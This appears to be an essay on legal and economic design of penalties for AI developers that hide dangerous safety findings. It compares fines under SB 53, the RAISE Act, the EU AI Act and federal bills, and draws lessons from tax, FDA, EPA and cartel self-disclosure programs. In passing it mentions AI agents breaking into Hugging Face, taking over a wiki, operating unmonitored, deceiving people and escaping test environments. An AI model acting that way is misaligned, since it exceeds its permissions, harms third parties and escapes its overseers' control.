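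Basing fines on culpability distinguishes an engineer's failure to forward an email from managers' deletion of logs. Under the US sentencing guidelines for companies, a judge multiplies a base fine by a factor between 0.05 and 4, depending partly on whether senior people took part and whether the company obstructed the investigation. This rewards companies that train staff and check for violations, but also companies that only appear to do so and managers who arrange not to be told. Intent was the hardest thing to prove in patent cases, so it makes more sense to adjust fines for culpability than to require proof of intent before imposing any fine.

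### The amounts in AI laws and bills

California's SB 53 has the simplest penalty, a fine that depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Only the attorney general can sue for it. Some summaries give a higher figure, including the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, which mentions fines of up to $10 million for repeated violations. The enacted law has no such tier. The number probably comes from an earlier draft, because a California Legislature analysis lists a cut in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million among the bill's changes.

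New York made the same cut in its 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act. The amended law sets the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation, down from $10 million, and at $3 million for each later one, down from $30 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*; New York State Senate, *Section 1427 Violations*, 2026). Illinois chose the same lower maximums for SB 315 and can also fine a developer that skips its yearly audit. The audit requirement begins in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

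These state penalties apply only to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but none of the three laws sets a fine for failing to report. For those developers, F is zero unless prosecutors can use another law.

New York and Illinois do charge large developers by the day for one omission, failing to file the form that lists their owners and contacts. The fine is $1,000 a day in New York, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly set the same rate. After 1,000 days, a developer would owe $1 million, which is also the maximum fine for hiding a first incident.

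The federal bills would fine developers for nondisclosure itself, by the day. Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer of any size could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that failed to register would owe $10,000 a day. The highest rate, $10 million per violation per day, would apply to a developer that disobeyed an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

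The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would set a maximum fine of $2 million and count each day of a violation as a separate offense. The Secretary of Commerce would have to consider the seriousness and length of the violation, the company's culpability, its record and any good-faith effort to comply.

The European Union is the only one of these jurisdictions to base fines on revenue. The European Commission's *Article 101* (2026) lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies to a provider that gives the Commission incomplete or misleading information when asked, or refuses it access to a model. The article refers to the provider's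 turnover without mentioning parent companies, so lawyers could dispute whether a parent's turnover counts.

### Testing the fines on the $50 billion developer

Reporting the dangerous capability would cost the $50 billion developer $42 million, so at a detection probability of 0.2 the smallest sufficient fine was $210 million. The table shows what each maximum would be for that company, assuming the law required it to report the finding. The last column is for a single violation that lasted a year.

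| Law or bill | Maximum fine | What it takes to reach $210 million | Lowest detection probability that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 210 violations | None |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 71 violations | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $1 million per violation per day | 210 days | 11.5% |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | $2 million per violation per day | 105 days | 5.8% |
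| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 0.42% of turnover | 2.8% |

The company earns $1 million about every ten minutes. Even if California caught every concealed finding, the company would still save $41 million by staying silent. Prosecutors might find several violations in one cover-up, such as a misleading transparency report, a false quarterly summary and a breach of the company's own framework, but they wouldn't find 210. The older, larger fines wouldn't have been enough either. Even New York's original $30 million fine for a repeat violation is less than the $42 million the company saves by not reporting.

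If a company has a 20% chance of being caught, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $200,000, so it deters the company from withholding anything that would cost less than that to report. That probably covers most of the routine documents that SB 53 requires, but not news that would delay a major launch.

The federal bills are stronger if the concealment lasts long enough. If officials discovered it after 30 days, the FRONTIER Act would allow a fine of at most $30 million for one violation, so the developer would do better to hide the finding even if it was certain to be caught. After two years the maximum would be $730 million, and a 5.8% chance of detection would be enough to make disclosure the better choice. A developer therefore has to guess how long a secret would last, and one that expects to be caught within weeks or not at all will see little reason to report.

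The EU's maximum fine for this company is $1.5 billion on the first day. That would make reporting cheaper than concealment if the probability of detection is above about 2.8%. If reporting cost a tenth of a month's revenue, or $420 million, the threshold would rise to 28%. If it cost a full month's revenue, the fine would be too small even if detection were certain.

These calculations use maximum fines, which regulators rarely impose. In 2020 Ireland's data protection regulator fined Twitter €450,000 for reporting a privacy breach late and documenting it poorly. The maximum was about $60 million, so Twitter paid less than 1% of it. The same share of $1.5 billion would be under $15 million, too little to deter our developer even if detection were certain. Twitter's delay was short and looked careless, so a regulator would presumably fine deliberate concealment more heavily. But if the Commission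 usually fined a tenth of the maximum, the probability of detection would have to be at least 28% to deter the developer.

A minimum fine would help. None of these laws or bills sets one for failing to report an incident, so a company's lawyers can ask for almost any reduction. The law could set a starting amount for deliberately concealing a serious incident and require officials to explain in writing why they imposed any fine below it.

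### No fines yet, and one large lawsuit

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a fine under any of these laws. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, and the Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models for only four months.

At the end of September, the California Attorney General's office (2026) announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* that it had demanded evidence from OpenAI in its formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in San Francisco on November 16, in what Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) describes as a sweeping case about models acting without proper safeguards. Bonta alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI misled the public and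 knowingly tested advanced models without adequate monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) also reports the accusation of deceptive safety claims. That accusation doesn't depend on a duty to report the break-in, which state officials had already said fell below SB 53's threshold.

California's older consumer laws can produce much larger penalties than SB 53 can. The state sued Johnson & Johnson for marketing pelvic mesh implants without properly disclosing serious risks. California's unfair competition and false advertising laws each allow up to $2,500 per violation. The trial judge set the penalty at $1,250 per violation but counted each misleading brochure and other communication separately. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties, or roughly 240,000 violations. The way a law counts violations can therefore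 matter more than the fine for each one. If SB 53 counted each day of nondisclosure as a separate violation, as the federal bills do, its $1 million maximum penalty could total up to $210 million over seven months.

But this method works better for deceptive marketing than for failure to disclose. A company that misleads 240,000 people has committed 240,000 violations, while one that withholds a single report from one state office may have committed only one.

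### Penalties that nobody collects

Drug regulation shows that a daily fine can have little effect in practice. Since 2007, federal law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public website, normally within a year of collecting the main data. The requirement is meant to stop companies and universities from publishing the trials that went well and withholding the rest. The law allows a fine of $10,000 a day, which inflation adjustments have raised to about $15,000.

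DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of them, late for 23% and not at all for 36%. Compliance hadn't improved since mid-2018, and the FDA had never fined anyone for breaking the reporting requirement.

The FDA's daily fine for late reporting starts only after the agency has sent the sponsor a formal notice and the sponsor has had 30 days to post its results. A sponsor that waits for the notice and then complies escapes the daily fine entirely, however late it was. People drafting AI penalties can easily avoid this weakness. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would count every day of a violation, whether or not officials had noticed it.

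The FDA sent its first formal notice in April 2021, to Acceleron Pharma, over a kidney cancer trial. By early 2025 it had sent only a handful more and still hadn't fined anyone. Informal letters seem to have achieved more. *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021) found that more than 90% of sponsors who received a preliminary warning went on to post their results. That figure may overstate the effect of a letter, since the FDA chose whom to write to, but it suggests that many sponsors were neglecting the rule because nobody had asked. Letters would do less to stop strategic omissions by AI developers, because officials know which trials are registered but can't ask a developer about a test that no outsider knows took place.

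Drug companies posted trial results on time more often than universities did, although neither group had paid any fines. Companies have larger compliance departments, and they depend on FDA approval for their other products. AI developers have less reason to keep a regulator happy as long as they don't need a license.

Reports of injuries to patients arrive on time more often. *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined about 1.6 million reports that should have reached the FDA within 15 days. About 10% were late, and more than 40,000 of the late reports involved a death. Reports of deaths were more likely to be late than other reports. Companies may have held back the most damaging news, as the theory of strategic omission predicts, or they may have taken longer to investigate deaths. The study could cover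 only reports that eventually arrived, so the true rate of noncompliance is higher by an unknown amount.

GlaxoSmithKline's 2012 settlement looks like the opposite case. The company agreed to pay $3 billion, then the largest health fraud settlement in American history. It pleaded guilty to three crimes, one of which was leaving safety data about its diabetes drug Avandia out of reports to the FDA between 2001 and 2007.

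Most of the $3 billion was for other conduct, chiefly promoting drugs for unapproved uses. The fine for the missing Avandia data was about $243 million, or 8% of the total. *The New York Times* reported that Avandia's sales were $10.4 billion over the years the settlement covered. If full reports would have cost the company even 3% of those sales, about $312 million, the fine was too small to deter it, even if it was certain to be caught. GlaxoSmithKline also paid $657 million to settle civil claims that it had misrepresented Avandia's safety, and it faced thousands of lawsuits from patients, so its total cost was much higher than the fine. But a company deciding whether to file a report compares the extra cost of withholding it with the cost of filing it, and a total like $3 billion is a poor guide to either.

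### How Congress replaced a flat tax penalty

Congress changed one of the tax code's fines for nondisclosure from a flat amount to a proportional one. Section 6707A, enacted in 2004, penalizes taxpayers who fail to tell the Internal Revenue Service that they took part in certain transactions it suspects of being tax shelters. For the most suspect group, which the agency lists by name, the fine was originally $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for a company, regardless of how much tax they had saved or whether they knew the transaction was on the list.

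Congress aimed the fine at large companies and wealthy investors, but it also hit small businesses. Some owners had bought employee benefit plans from insurance salespeople and later learned that the IRS had listed the plans. An owner and their company could each be fined for the same plan, for a total of $300,000 for every year they failed to disclose it. Some had saved only a few thousand dollars in tax. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an official who represents taxpayers inside the IRS, warned that the penalty could bankrupt families who had never meant to use a shelter. In 2009 the IRS suspended collection in smaller cases while Congress worked on a change.

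The Small Business Jobs Act of 2010 set the fine at 75% of the tax that the transaction saved. It kept the old amounts as maximums and added minimums of $5,000 for individuals and $10,000 for companies. A company that saved $4,000 through a listed shelter now owes $10,000 instead of $200,000. One that saved $100,000 owes $75,000.

The change made the fine fairer for small taxpayers but left it very small for large ones. A company that saved $10 million would owe $7.5 million at 75%, but the maximum reduces this to $200,000, or 2% of what it saved. For companies, the fine is proportional only when the saving is between about $13,000 and $267,000. SB 53's maximum has a similar effect. A court can adjust the fine for severity up to $1 million, but for a company with $50 billion in revenue, reporting almost any serious finding would cost more than that.

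The 75% rate is also too low to deter much on its own. Suppose a shelter saved a company $100,000 in tax, and the IRS would deny the saving if it knew about the shelter. Disclosure would cost the company $100,000, and staying silent and getting caught would cost it $175,000, so silence is cheaper on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 57%. Interest and other penalties for unpaid tax lower that threshold, but the IRS catches far fewer than half of all hidden shelters.

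An AI law could keep the structure and change the numbers. It could set the fine at five times the cost the developer avoided by staying silent, with a minimum of $10 million for large developers and a maximum of 3% of the group's worldwide revenue. That would come to $210 million in the example. If officials couldn't estimate that cost, they could use a daily rate instead. To avoid repeating the mistake of 2004, the law would need a lower minimum for a startup that carelessly missed a deadline.

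### When larger fines lead to more hiding

A common objection to large fines is that companies will respond by hiding things better. Whether they do depends on what the fine is for. A fine for the underlying violation usually does encourage hiding, because a company that reports the violation is certain to pay a fine it might have avoided by keeping quiet.

Under European privacy law, a company can be fined more than twenty times as much for a security failure as for reporting it poorly. In 2024 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €251 million over a breach that had exposed data from about 29 million Facebook accounts. Meta had reported the breach within days. Of the total, €240 million was for designing the system badly and €11 million was for reporting the breach incompletely and failing to document it. Total silence would presumably cost more than an incomplete report, but these fines do little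 to encourage openness.

A fine for concealment alone can backfire if a company can pay to make discovery less likely. In 2016 hackers copied the data of 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. The company revealed the breach a year later, under a new chief executive, and paid the states $148 million. A jury later convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation.

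Suppose the developer could spend $10 million on such measures and cut the detection probability from 0.2 to 0.1. With a $90 million fine, it would stay silent without spending the money, because the measures would save only $9 million in expected fines. With a $210 million fine, it would spend the money, and silence would cost $31 million on average, still less than the $42 million cost of reporting. Raising the fine from $90 million to $210 million would therefore halve the chance of detection without producing any more reports. The developer would report only if the fine reached $320 million.

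The objection thus applies to a middle range of fines, which in this example runs from $100 million to $320 million. Lawmakers can address it by raising the fine further or by making concealment harder. The economist Arun Malik showed in 1990 that the largest possible fine isn't always best when offenders can spend money to avoid detection. Rules that require developers to preserve test logs, with criminal penalties for destroying them, make it more expensive to reduce the chance of detection. If the cheapest way to halve that chance cost $21 million instead of $10 million, the original $210 million fine would be enough again.

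Daily fines can discourage a company that has already missed its deadline from reporting. Suppose that officials have a 0.2 chance of discovering the concealment on day 500 and will otherwise never discover it. At $1 million a day, silence costs $100 million on average, while reporting on the first day costs $43 million, including that day's fine. By day 58, the accumulated fine has raised the cost of reporting to $100 million, and after that silence is cheaper. Doubling the daily rate extends the period in which reporting is cheaper, but only to day 79. After day 100, no daily rate would make reporting cheaper unless the law forgave part of the accumulated fine.

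## Reducing penalties for developers that report first

Charging developers less when they come forward can bring in reports they would otherwise withhold. Some public libraries let borrowers return long-overdue books for a small part of the fine, because someone who owes $40 on a $15 book would otherwise probably keep it. A developer that has hidden an incident for 100 days, at $1 million a day, has a similar reason to stay silent, and so does one whose report would reveal that it broke the law. However, reduced penalties may also lead companies to take less care to obey the law, because they know they can settle cheaply later.

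### How large the discount should be

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how to discount penalties for self-reporting without weakening deterrence. In their model, officials examine a random share of people and penalize those who broke a rule. People can also confess before any examination and pay a smaller, certain amount. Suppose the penalty for a violation is $100 million and officials would discover it one time in five. A guilty company that says nothing then pays $20 million on average. If officials charge slightly less than $20 million for a confession, the company pays less on average by confessing. Breaking the rule still costs almost as much as before, so a company that would have obeyed it still does.

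With the discount, the state learns of many more violations while conducting slightly fewer examinations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies commit the violation. Without the discount, if officials examine one company in five, they conduct 200 examinations, catch about 20 offenders and collect $2 billion. With it, all 100 offenders confess and pay about $20 million each, which also comes to $2 billion. Officials then examine a fifth of the other 900 companies, or 180. They can't stop examining companies, because offenders confess only as long as staying silent is risky.

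Kaplow and Shavell also considered violations of different sizes, where a company might confess to a small violation to hide a large one. They found that officials should examine companies that report nothing most often, those that report minor violations less often, and those that report the worst violations not at all. The penalty for lying should be as high as the law allows. If the discount works, officials will rarely have to impose that penalty.

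The discount should shrink as officials gather evidence. If the penalty is $100 million and a subpoena has raised the chance of proving the violation from 0.2 to 0.8, staying silent costs $80 million on average, and a company that confesses at that point should pay almost that much. Kaplow and Shavell thought that discounts in practice were often too small to make people confess. Some offenders also know that officials are unlikely to catch them. A developer that puts the chance at one in twenty expects silence to cost $5 million, so it won't pay $20 million to confess.

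### Combining the discount with a penalty for silence

In this model, the payment is the only cost of confessing. But the $50 billion developer from the earlier examples would also lose $42 million from delay and lost sales if it reported its dangerous capability. If it has also broken its own published safety rules, and the penalty for that is $100 million, staying silent would cost it $20 million on average. That is less than it would lose by reporting, so without a concealment penalty it would stay silent even if the state offered it full immunity.

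A discount therefore has to be combined with a concealment penalty. The table uses the earlier formula to show how large that penalty must be. It assumes that the developer broke its rules and saved $15 million by switching off the monitoring of its agents.

| What a developer that reports pays for the violation | Smallest sufficient concealment penalty | Its gain or loss from switching off the monitoring |
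|---|---|---|
| $100 million (no discount) | $610 million | Loses $85 million |
| $20 million | $210 million | Loses $5 million |
| Nothing (full immunity) | $110 million | Gains $15 million |

The $210 million in the middle row is also the smallest sufficient penalty for a developer that found the same capability without breaking any rule. This is no coincidence. If a developer that reports pays the expected penalty, pS, the formula becomes:

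F ≥ (D + pS)/p − S = D/p

The ordinary penalty drops out, so lawmakers can set one concealment penalty for both kinds of developer.

With immunity, a concealment penalty of $110 million is enough only for a developer that broke a rule and has another $100 million to lose if officials find out. A developer with a clean record would still hide its dangerous capability unless the penalty were $210 million. Lawmakers who want both to report need the higher penalty, so on these numbers immunity brings in no extra reports. Its main effect is to let the developer that broke the rule keep the $15 million it saved on monitoring.

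The advantage of offering no discount is that breaking the rules could cost developers five times as much as it does with the discount. If the state could credibly threaten a $610 million penalty for concealment, developers would report their violations and pay the full $100 million. No American law on frontier AI comes close to a penalty of that size, and the discount is for legislatures that can't or won't set one.

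A developer also has to believe that it will get the discount. If it thinks it is equally likely to pay $20 million or the full $100 million, its expected payment is $60 million, and the concealment penalty would have to be $410 million. Guaranteeing the discount in the statute could lower that penalty by $200 million, which is a good reason not to leave the reduction to a prosecutor's discretion.

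### Getting problems fixed early

Reporting a violation can also prevent harm. In a model from *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999), companies that report a violation always make the repairs that are worth making, while those that hide one clean up only if officials catch them.

Suppose the developer's unmonitored agents left security holes in other companies' systems. Warning those companies and helping them close the holes would cost $5 million and prevent $30 million in damage. The repair always happens if the developer reports the problem, but only one time in five if the developer hides it, even assuming officials always arrive before the damage occurs. Reporting is therefore worth $20 million to society on average, on top of any savings in enforcement.

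Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, point out that a company that finds a violation, corrects it and tells nobody might well count as a regulatory success. That seems right for a leaking pipe, but a quiet repair is less satisfactory in AI, because other developers may have the same weakness and officials would not know to warn them.

### Disclosing a doubtful tax position

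Developers, like taxpayers, will often be unsure whether they have anything to confess. A company might claim a deduction that saves it $1 million in tax without knowing whether the courts would allow it. If the IRS successfully challenges the deduction, the company owes the tax plus interest, and often an accuracy penalty of 20%, or $200,000. The company can generally avoid the penalty for a large understatement of tax by describing the deduction on Form 8275, attached to its return. The deduction must have a reasonable basis, meaning that it is more than merely arguable, and the form doesn't protect tax shelters.

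This protection covers only the penalty, and the form draws attention to the deduction. If disclosing the deduction raised the chance of a successful challenge from 10% to 30%, the company would lose an average of $300,000 by disclosing and $120,000, including the penalty, by not disclosing. Disclosing would be better only if the chance of a successful challenge without it were above 25%. A taxpayer who expects an audit anyway, as many large companies do, has much more reason to file the form.

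An AI law could use the same idea for events that may or may not be reportable. For example, a developer that decided in the summer of 2026 that the law didn't cover its agents' takeover of a wiki could have sent officials a short confidential notice describing the event and explaining its reasoning. If officials disagreed, they could demand a full report but not impose a concealment penalty. The notice would have to state the facts clearly enough for officials to judge for themselves whether the event was reportable, so "Some agents behaved unexpectedly online" would not be enough.

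Tax law also rewards people who correct a return before the IRS contacts them about it. Unless they committed fraud, they normally owe the missing tax and interest but not the 20% penalty. This gives taxpayers a reason to correct errors before the IRS notices them.

### What happened to hidden offshore accounts

The largest American experiment with this kind of discount began in 2009. The Swiss bank UBS had just admitted helping American clients evade tax and agreed to give the government some of their names, so Americans with secret foreign accounts had reason to worry. The IRS let those who came forward settle by paying up to six years of back taxes, interest and the usual penalties, plus 20% of the highest balance in their accounts. The law allowed a penalty of up to half the balance for each year that someone willfully failed to report an account, and prosecutors could also seek prison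 sentences.

The IRS raised the charge to 25% in 2011 and 27.5% in 2012. From 2014 it charged 50% if the taxpayer's bank was already publicly under investigation, which is largely consistent with Kaplow and Shavell's theory. It also created a cheaper option for people whose omissions were not willful. By the time the main program closed in 2018, about 56,000 taxpayers had used it or its predecessors and paid a total of $11.1 billion.

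In *Taxing Hidden Wealth* (2020), Niels Johannesen and four colleagues used confidential tax records to estimate that the crackdown led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth around $100 billion, which brought in between $0.6 billion and $1.2 billion a year in extra tax. Most of these people began reporting their accounts without using the disclosure programs or admitting that they had hidden the accounts before.

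These quiet disclosures gave the IRS more tax in future years but let people avoid paying what they owed for past years. A developer could do something similar by describing a dangerous behavior in its next transparency report as if its testers had just found it. The law should therefore require developers to state in every report when they first learned of the problem, and should treat a false date as concealment.

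We also can't tell from the study how much the discount achieved by itself, because the IRS introduced it while banks were handing over names. Without the UBS case, the discount might have attracted few people.

The main objection to such programs is that a lower penalty for confession encourages people to evade tax. Dominika Langenmayr's model in *Voluntary disclosure of evaded taxes* (2017) predicts this effect, but the state still collects more revenue after administrative costs. Langenmayr also found evidence that the 2009 program increased evasion. One reason to expect this is that the right to confess later works like insurance. Someone can open a secret account, wait to see whether the bank attracts investigators, and come forward only if it does.

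An AI developer could use a discount in the same way. Suppose, ignoring the cost of bad news and the concealment penalty, that a developer is deciding whether to break a rule that carries a $100 million penalty. It thinks the chance of detection is equally likely to turn out to be 5% or 35%, depending on whether an outsider starts asking questions. Without a discount, the violation costs it $20 million on average. If it can always confess for $20 million, it will stay silent when the risk is 5%, at an average cost of $5 million, and confess when the risk is 35%. The violation then costs only $12.5 million on average. If the price of confession rises to $35 million when the risk rises to 35%, the average goes back to $20 million. A fixed discount that stays available until the last moment therefore weakens deterrence, but a discount that shrinks as detection becomes more likely doesn't have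 to.

### Why companies confessed to paperwork

Officials can count the money that tax programs recover, so they can tell fairly easily whether the confessions matter. Since 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered reduced penalties for confessing to a much wider range of violations, and it received many confessions to minor ones.

The EPA divides a fine into the money the company saved by breaking the rules and an amount for the gravity of the violation. Under its revised policy of 2000, the EPA could waive the whole gravity portion if a company found the violation through regular self-audits, reported it within 21 days and corrected it within 60. The company also had to report before the government or a private plaintiff prompted it, take steps to prevent a recurrence and cooperate with officials. If the company found the violation in some other way, the EPA could waive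 75% of the gravity portion. The policy excluded repeated violations and those that had caused or might cause serious harm.

The EPA celebrated the number of companies that came forward, about 670 by October 1999. Pfaff and Sanchirico examined what companies disclosed by comparing 137 cases under the policy, covering about 3,400 violations, with thousands of ordinary enforcement cases from 1994 to 1999. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations, compared with 17% of the violations that ordinary enforcement uncovered. In one case, the telephone company GTE disclosed 600 violations, 511 of which were failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid.

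A paperwork violation can be serious if it leaves firefighters unaware of what a warehouse contains, so the researchers also compared fines before any reduction. The average was $5,674 per violation for companies that confessed, $17,800 in ordinary administrative cases, and more than $527,000 in cases that went to court.

One possible explanation is that companies used minor confessions to distract the agency from bigger problems. Another is that they searched for paperwork violations because these were easy to find. Companies may also have avoided confessing to illegal pollution because it could help neighbors sue them, a risk that correcting a missing form usually didn't carry.

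The structure of the discount offers a further explanation. The EPA still made companies repay what they had saved, so confession was attractive only if the gravity portion made up most of the fine. If x is that portion's share of the fine and p is the chance of detection, a company should confess when:

x > 1 − p

At a detection probability of 0.2, the share of the fine waived for reporting first has to exceed 80%. GTE had saved only $52,264 by not reporting its batteries, while the gravity portion of its fine was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. By contrast, a factory that had saved millions by not installing a filter would have had to pay most of its fine even if it confessed. Pfaff and Sanchirico lacked the data to test these explanations against one another, but in five of the seven other cases with known figures, the money saved was also 2% of the fine or less.

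The same problem would arise in AI. If the developer had saved $30 million by switching off its monitoring and had to repay all of it on reporting, the smallest concealment penalty that would make it report would rise from $210 million to $260 million. Lawmakers have good reasons to recover the savings, because otherwise developers would profit from breaking the rules and then reporting it. But if lawmakers recover the savings without raising the concealment penalty, developers will mostly report violations that saved them little money.

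The evidence on inspections is more encouraging. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to report their own violations under the EPA's policy if they had recently faced an inspection or another enforcement action, though other researchers found no such link. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators inspected companies less after they reported violations. The companies that reported and committed to policing themselves went on to comply better and pollute less, so the agency's trust seems to have been justified on average.

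Officials shouldn't always inspect a developer less because it has confessed. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008) presents a model in which companies find, report and repair more accidental violations when they are promised gentler treatment. Under some conditions, however, they also confess instead of obeying the rules. Because there are only a handful of large frontier developers, officials can keep inspecting all of them. They should be especially reluctant to inspect a developer less because it has reported many trivial matters.

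### Cartels and corporate crime

Competition authorities use confession to break up cartels, in which rival companies secretly agree to raise prices. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has given automatic immunity from criminal prosecution to the first company to confess before an investigation begins, if it meets certain conditions. The others can't get the same deal, so each has to worry that another will confess first. Suppose officials have a one-in-five chance of discovering a two-company cartel by themselves. If one member thinks there is an even chance that the other will confess, it should put the chance of exposure at three in five.

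Researchers can't count the cartels that nobody discovered. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) therefore modeled how discoveries should change if leniency works, with a jump at first as nervous companies confess and a later fall as fewer cartels form. Miller tested the model on all the cartel charges US authorities issued over 20 years and found results consistent with both better detection and stronger deterrence. Steffen Brenner, however, found no evidence that the European Commission's first leniency program, from 1996, made collusion harder.

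In theory, leniency may also encourage companies to form cartels, because it lowers the expected cost of joining one (Motta and Polo, 2003, *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*). In their model, the benefits for enforcement outweigh this harm if the authorities design the policy well.

Cartel members also seem to wait to confess until they fear getting caught. Leslie Marx, Claudio Mezzetti and Robert Marshall estimated in 2015 that 80% to 90% of leniency applications reached the Justice Department after it had opened an investigation. An AI developer hiding a test result has no co-conspirator who might report first, so the same discount would probably attract fewer early confessions from developers than from cartels.

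American law reduces some private claims too. A cartel member that wins leniency and helps the victims with their lawsuits can pay them only for the losses it caused, instead of triple damages. The victims still get compensation, and the company risks less by confessing. Lawmakers could offer AI developers a similar reduction where state law allows multiple or punitive damages.

In March 2026, the Justice Department adopted a single policy for most other corporate crimes. It replaced the separate policies of the department's divisions and local US attorneys, according to the National Law Review. Prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily reports its crime, fully cooperates and promptly repairs the damage. According to the National Law Review, especially serious misconduct or another offense within the previous five years can disqualify a company, and even one that escapes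 prosecution must give up its illegal gains and compensate victims where appropriate.

A company that narrowly misses these conditions normally gets an agreement not to prosecute and a 50% to 75% cut in its penalty. McDermott's *DOJ incentivizes corporate self-disclosures in first uniform policy* explains that a company can narrowly miss them because the department already knew about the crime or because the company waited too long. A company can also miss them because it already had a duty to report.

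Under this last rule, if the FRONTIER Act required a developer to report an incident and the report revealed a crime, the developer could get only the smaller reward, however quickly it came forward. Most breaches of AI reporting laws would be civil matters outside the policy. But if officials applied the same cuts to the $100 million penalty in the example, a developer that reported would pay between $25 million and $50 million, and the smallest sufficient concealment penalty would be between $235 million and $360 million.

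An AI statute should give developers that report on time the full discount for the underlying violation, even when the law requires the report. The department's reluctance is understandable, because it seems odd to reward a company for doing what the law requires. But in Kaplow and Shavell's model, the discount works whether or not the report is compulsory, and a reporting requirement can be hard to enforce when only the company knows the facts.

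The Justice Department also publicizes its leniency, and in an earlier version of its policy it said it would make public every decision not to prosecute under that policy. Publicity helps other companies see that the promise is real, but it makes reporting more damaging for an AI developer and may alert rivals. Officials could publish the terms of each settlement promptly and withhold the developer's name and technical details until disclosure is safe.

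Securities regulators have usually been less specific. In a 2001 statement known as the Seaboard Report, the Securities and Exchange Commission said it would consider whether a company had policed itself, reported its misconduct, repaired the damage and cooperated, but it promised no particular reduction. The reduction can still be large. In 2023 the Commission found that View, which makes windows that darken electronically, had failed to disclose $28 million in expected costs for replacing defective products. It didn't fine the company, because View had reported the problem itself, cooperated and improved its controls. Lawyers can cite such cases, but a developer still can't calculate how much its penalty would be reduced before it decides whether to report itself.

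### Conditions for AI developers

The older programs reduce penalties under similar conditions, some of which suit AI better than others. The table compares the EPA's and the Justice Department's policies with a possible rule for AI developers.

| | EPA, 2000 | Justice Department, 2026 | Possible AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discovery | Before the government or a plaintiff prompts the report | Before the department knows, for the full reward | Before officials or the public connect the problem to the developer |
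| Deadline | 21 days | No unreasonable delay | The legal reporting deadline, with a smaller discount afterwards |
| Repair | Within 60 days | Timely | Immediate containment, then repair on an agreed schedule |
| Repeated violations | Excluded | Can disqualify within five years | Higher payment and higher concealment penalty |
| Serious harm | Excluded | Especially serious misconduct can disqualify | Included |
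| What the company still pays | The money it saved | Illegal gains and compensation | Compensation, plus the expected penalty or the money it saved, whichever is larger |

*Discovery.* Officials may know about an event without knowing who caused it. Hugging Face announced its break-in five days before OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible. If a penalty had applied, OpenAI's announcement should have earned a discount because it ended the search for a culprit. OpenAI should not have earned a discount for confirming the wiki incident a day after outside researchers published their findings. A confidential report to officials before the researchers published should have qualified, even if the public didn't know about it.

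A company that misses the deadline still needs a reason to come forward. In the earlier example of a $1 million daily fine, silence cost the developer $100 million on average, and reporting on day 100 cost it $142 million. If the law forgave 90% of the accumulated fine, reporting on that day would cost $52 million. Reporting would remain cheaper than silence up to day 500, when officials might discover the secret.

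Reduced penalties can make it profitable to report late. A developer might hide a finding for 30 days, launch its model on time and then report, paying a total of $3 million in daily fines to avoid a delay that would have cost it $42 million. A late reporter should therefore also repay whatever it gained by waiting. That gain will be hard to estimate, but the developer's internal launch plans should help.

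A developer that makes an honest mistake in its first report and later corrects it should keep its discount. The discount should cover only the facts the developer reports, so it shouldn't reduce the penalty for a hidden violation that an audit finds later.

Some AI problems have no known fix. A developer can disconnect an agent, replace stolen passwords and warn victims within hours, but it may not know how to stop its models from deceiving people. Requiring a complete fix within 60 days would exclude some of the most important reports from reduced penalties. It makes more sense to require the developer to contain the danger at once and then carry out a repair plan that officials have accepted.

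If a developer can pay $20 million every time it switches off its monitoring, it may treat the payment as a license fee. Taking away the discount after the first violation would encourage it to hide the second, because the smallest penalty that would deter concealment would go back up to $610 million. The law could instead raise both the payment and the concealment penalty. A developer might pay $50 million if it reported a second similar violation, and face a concealment penalty of at least $360 million if it stayed silent. A repeated incident isn't always a repeated violation, because agents may escape from a test environment twice even though the developer properly repaired the first weakness.

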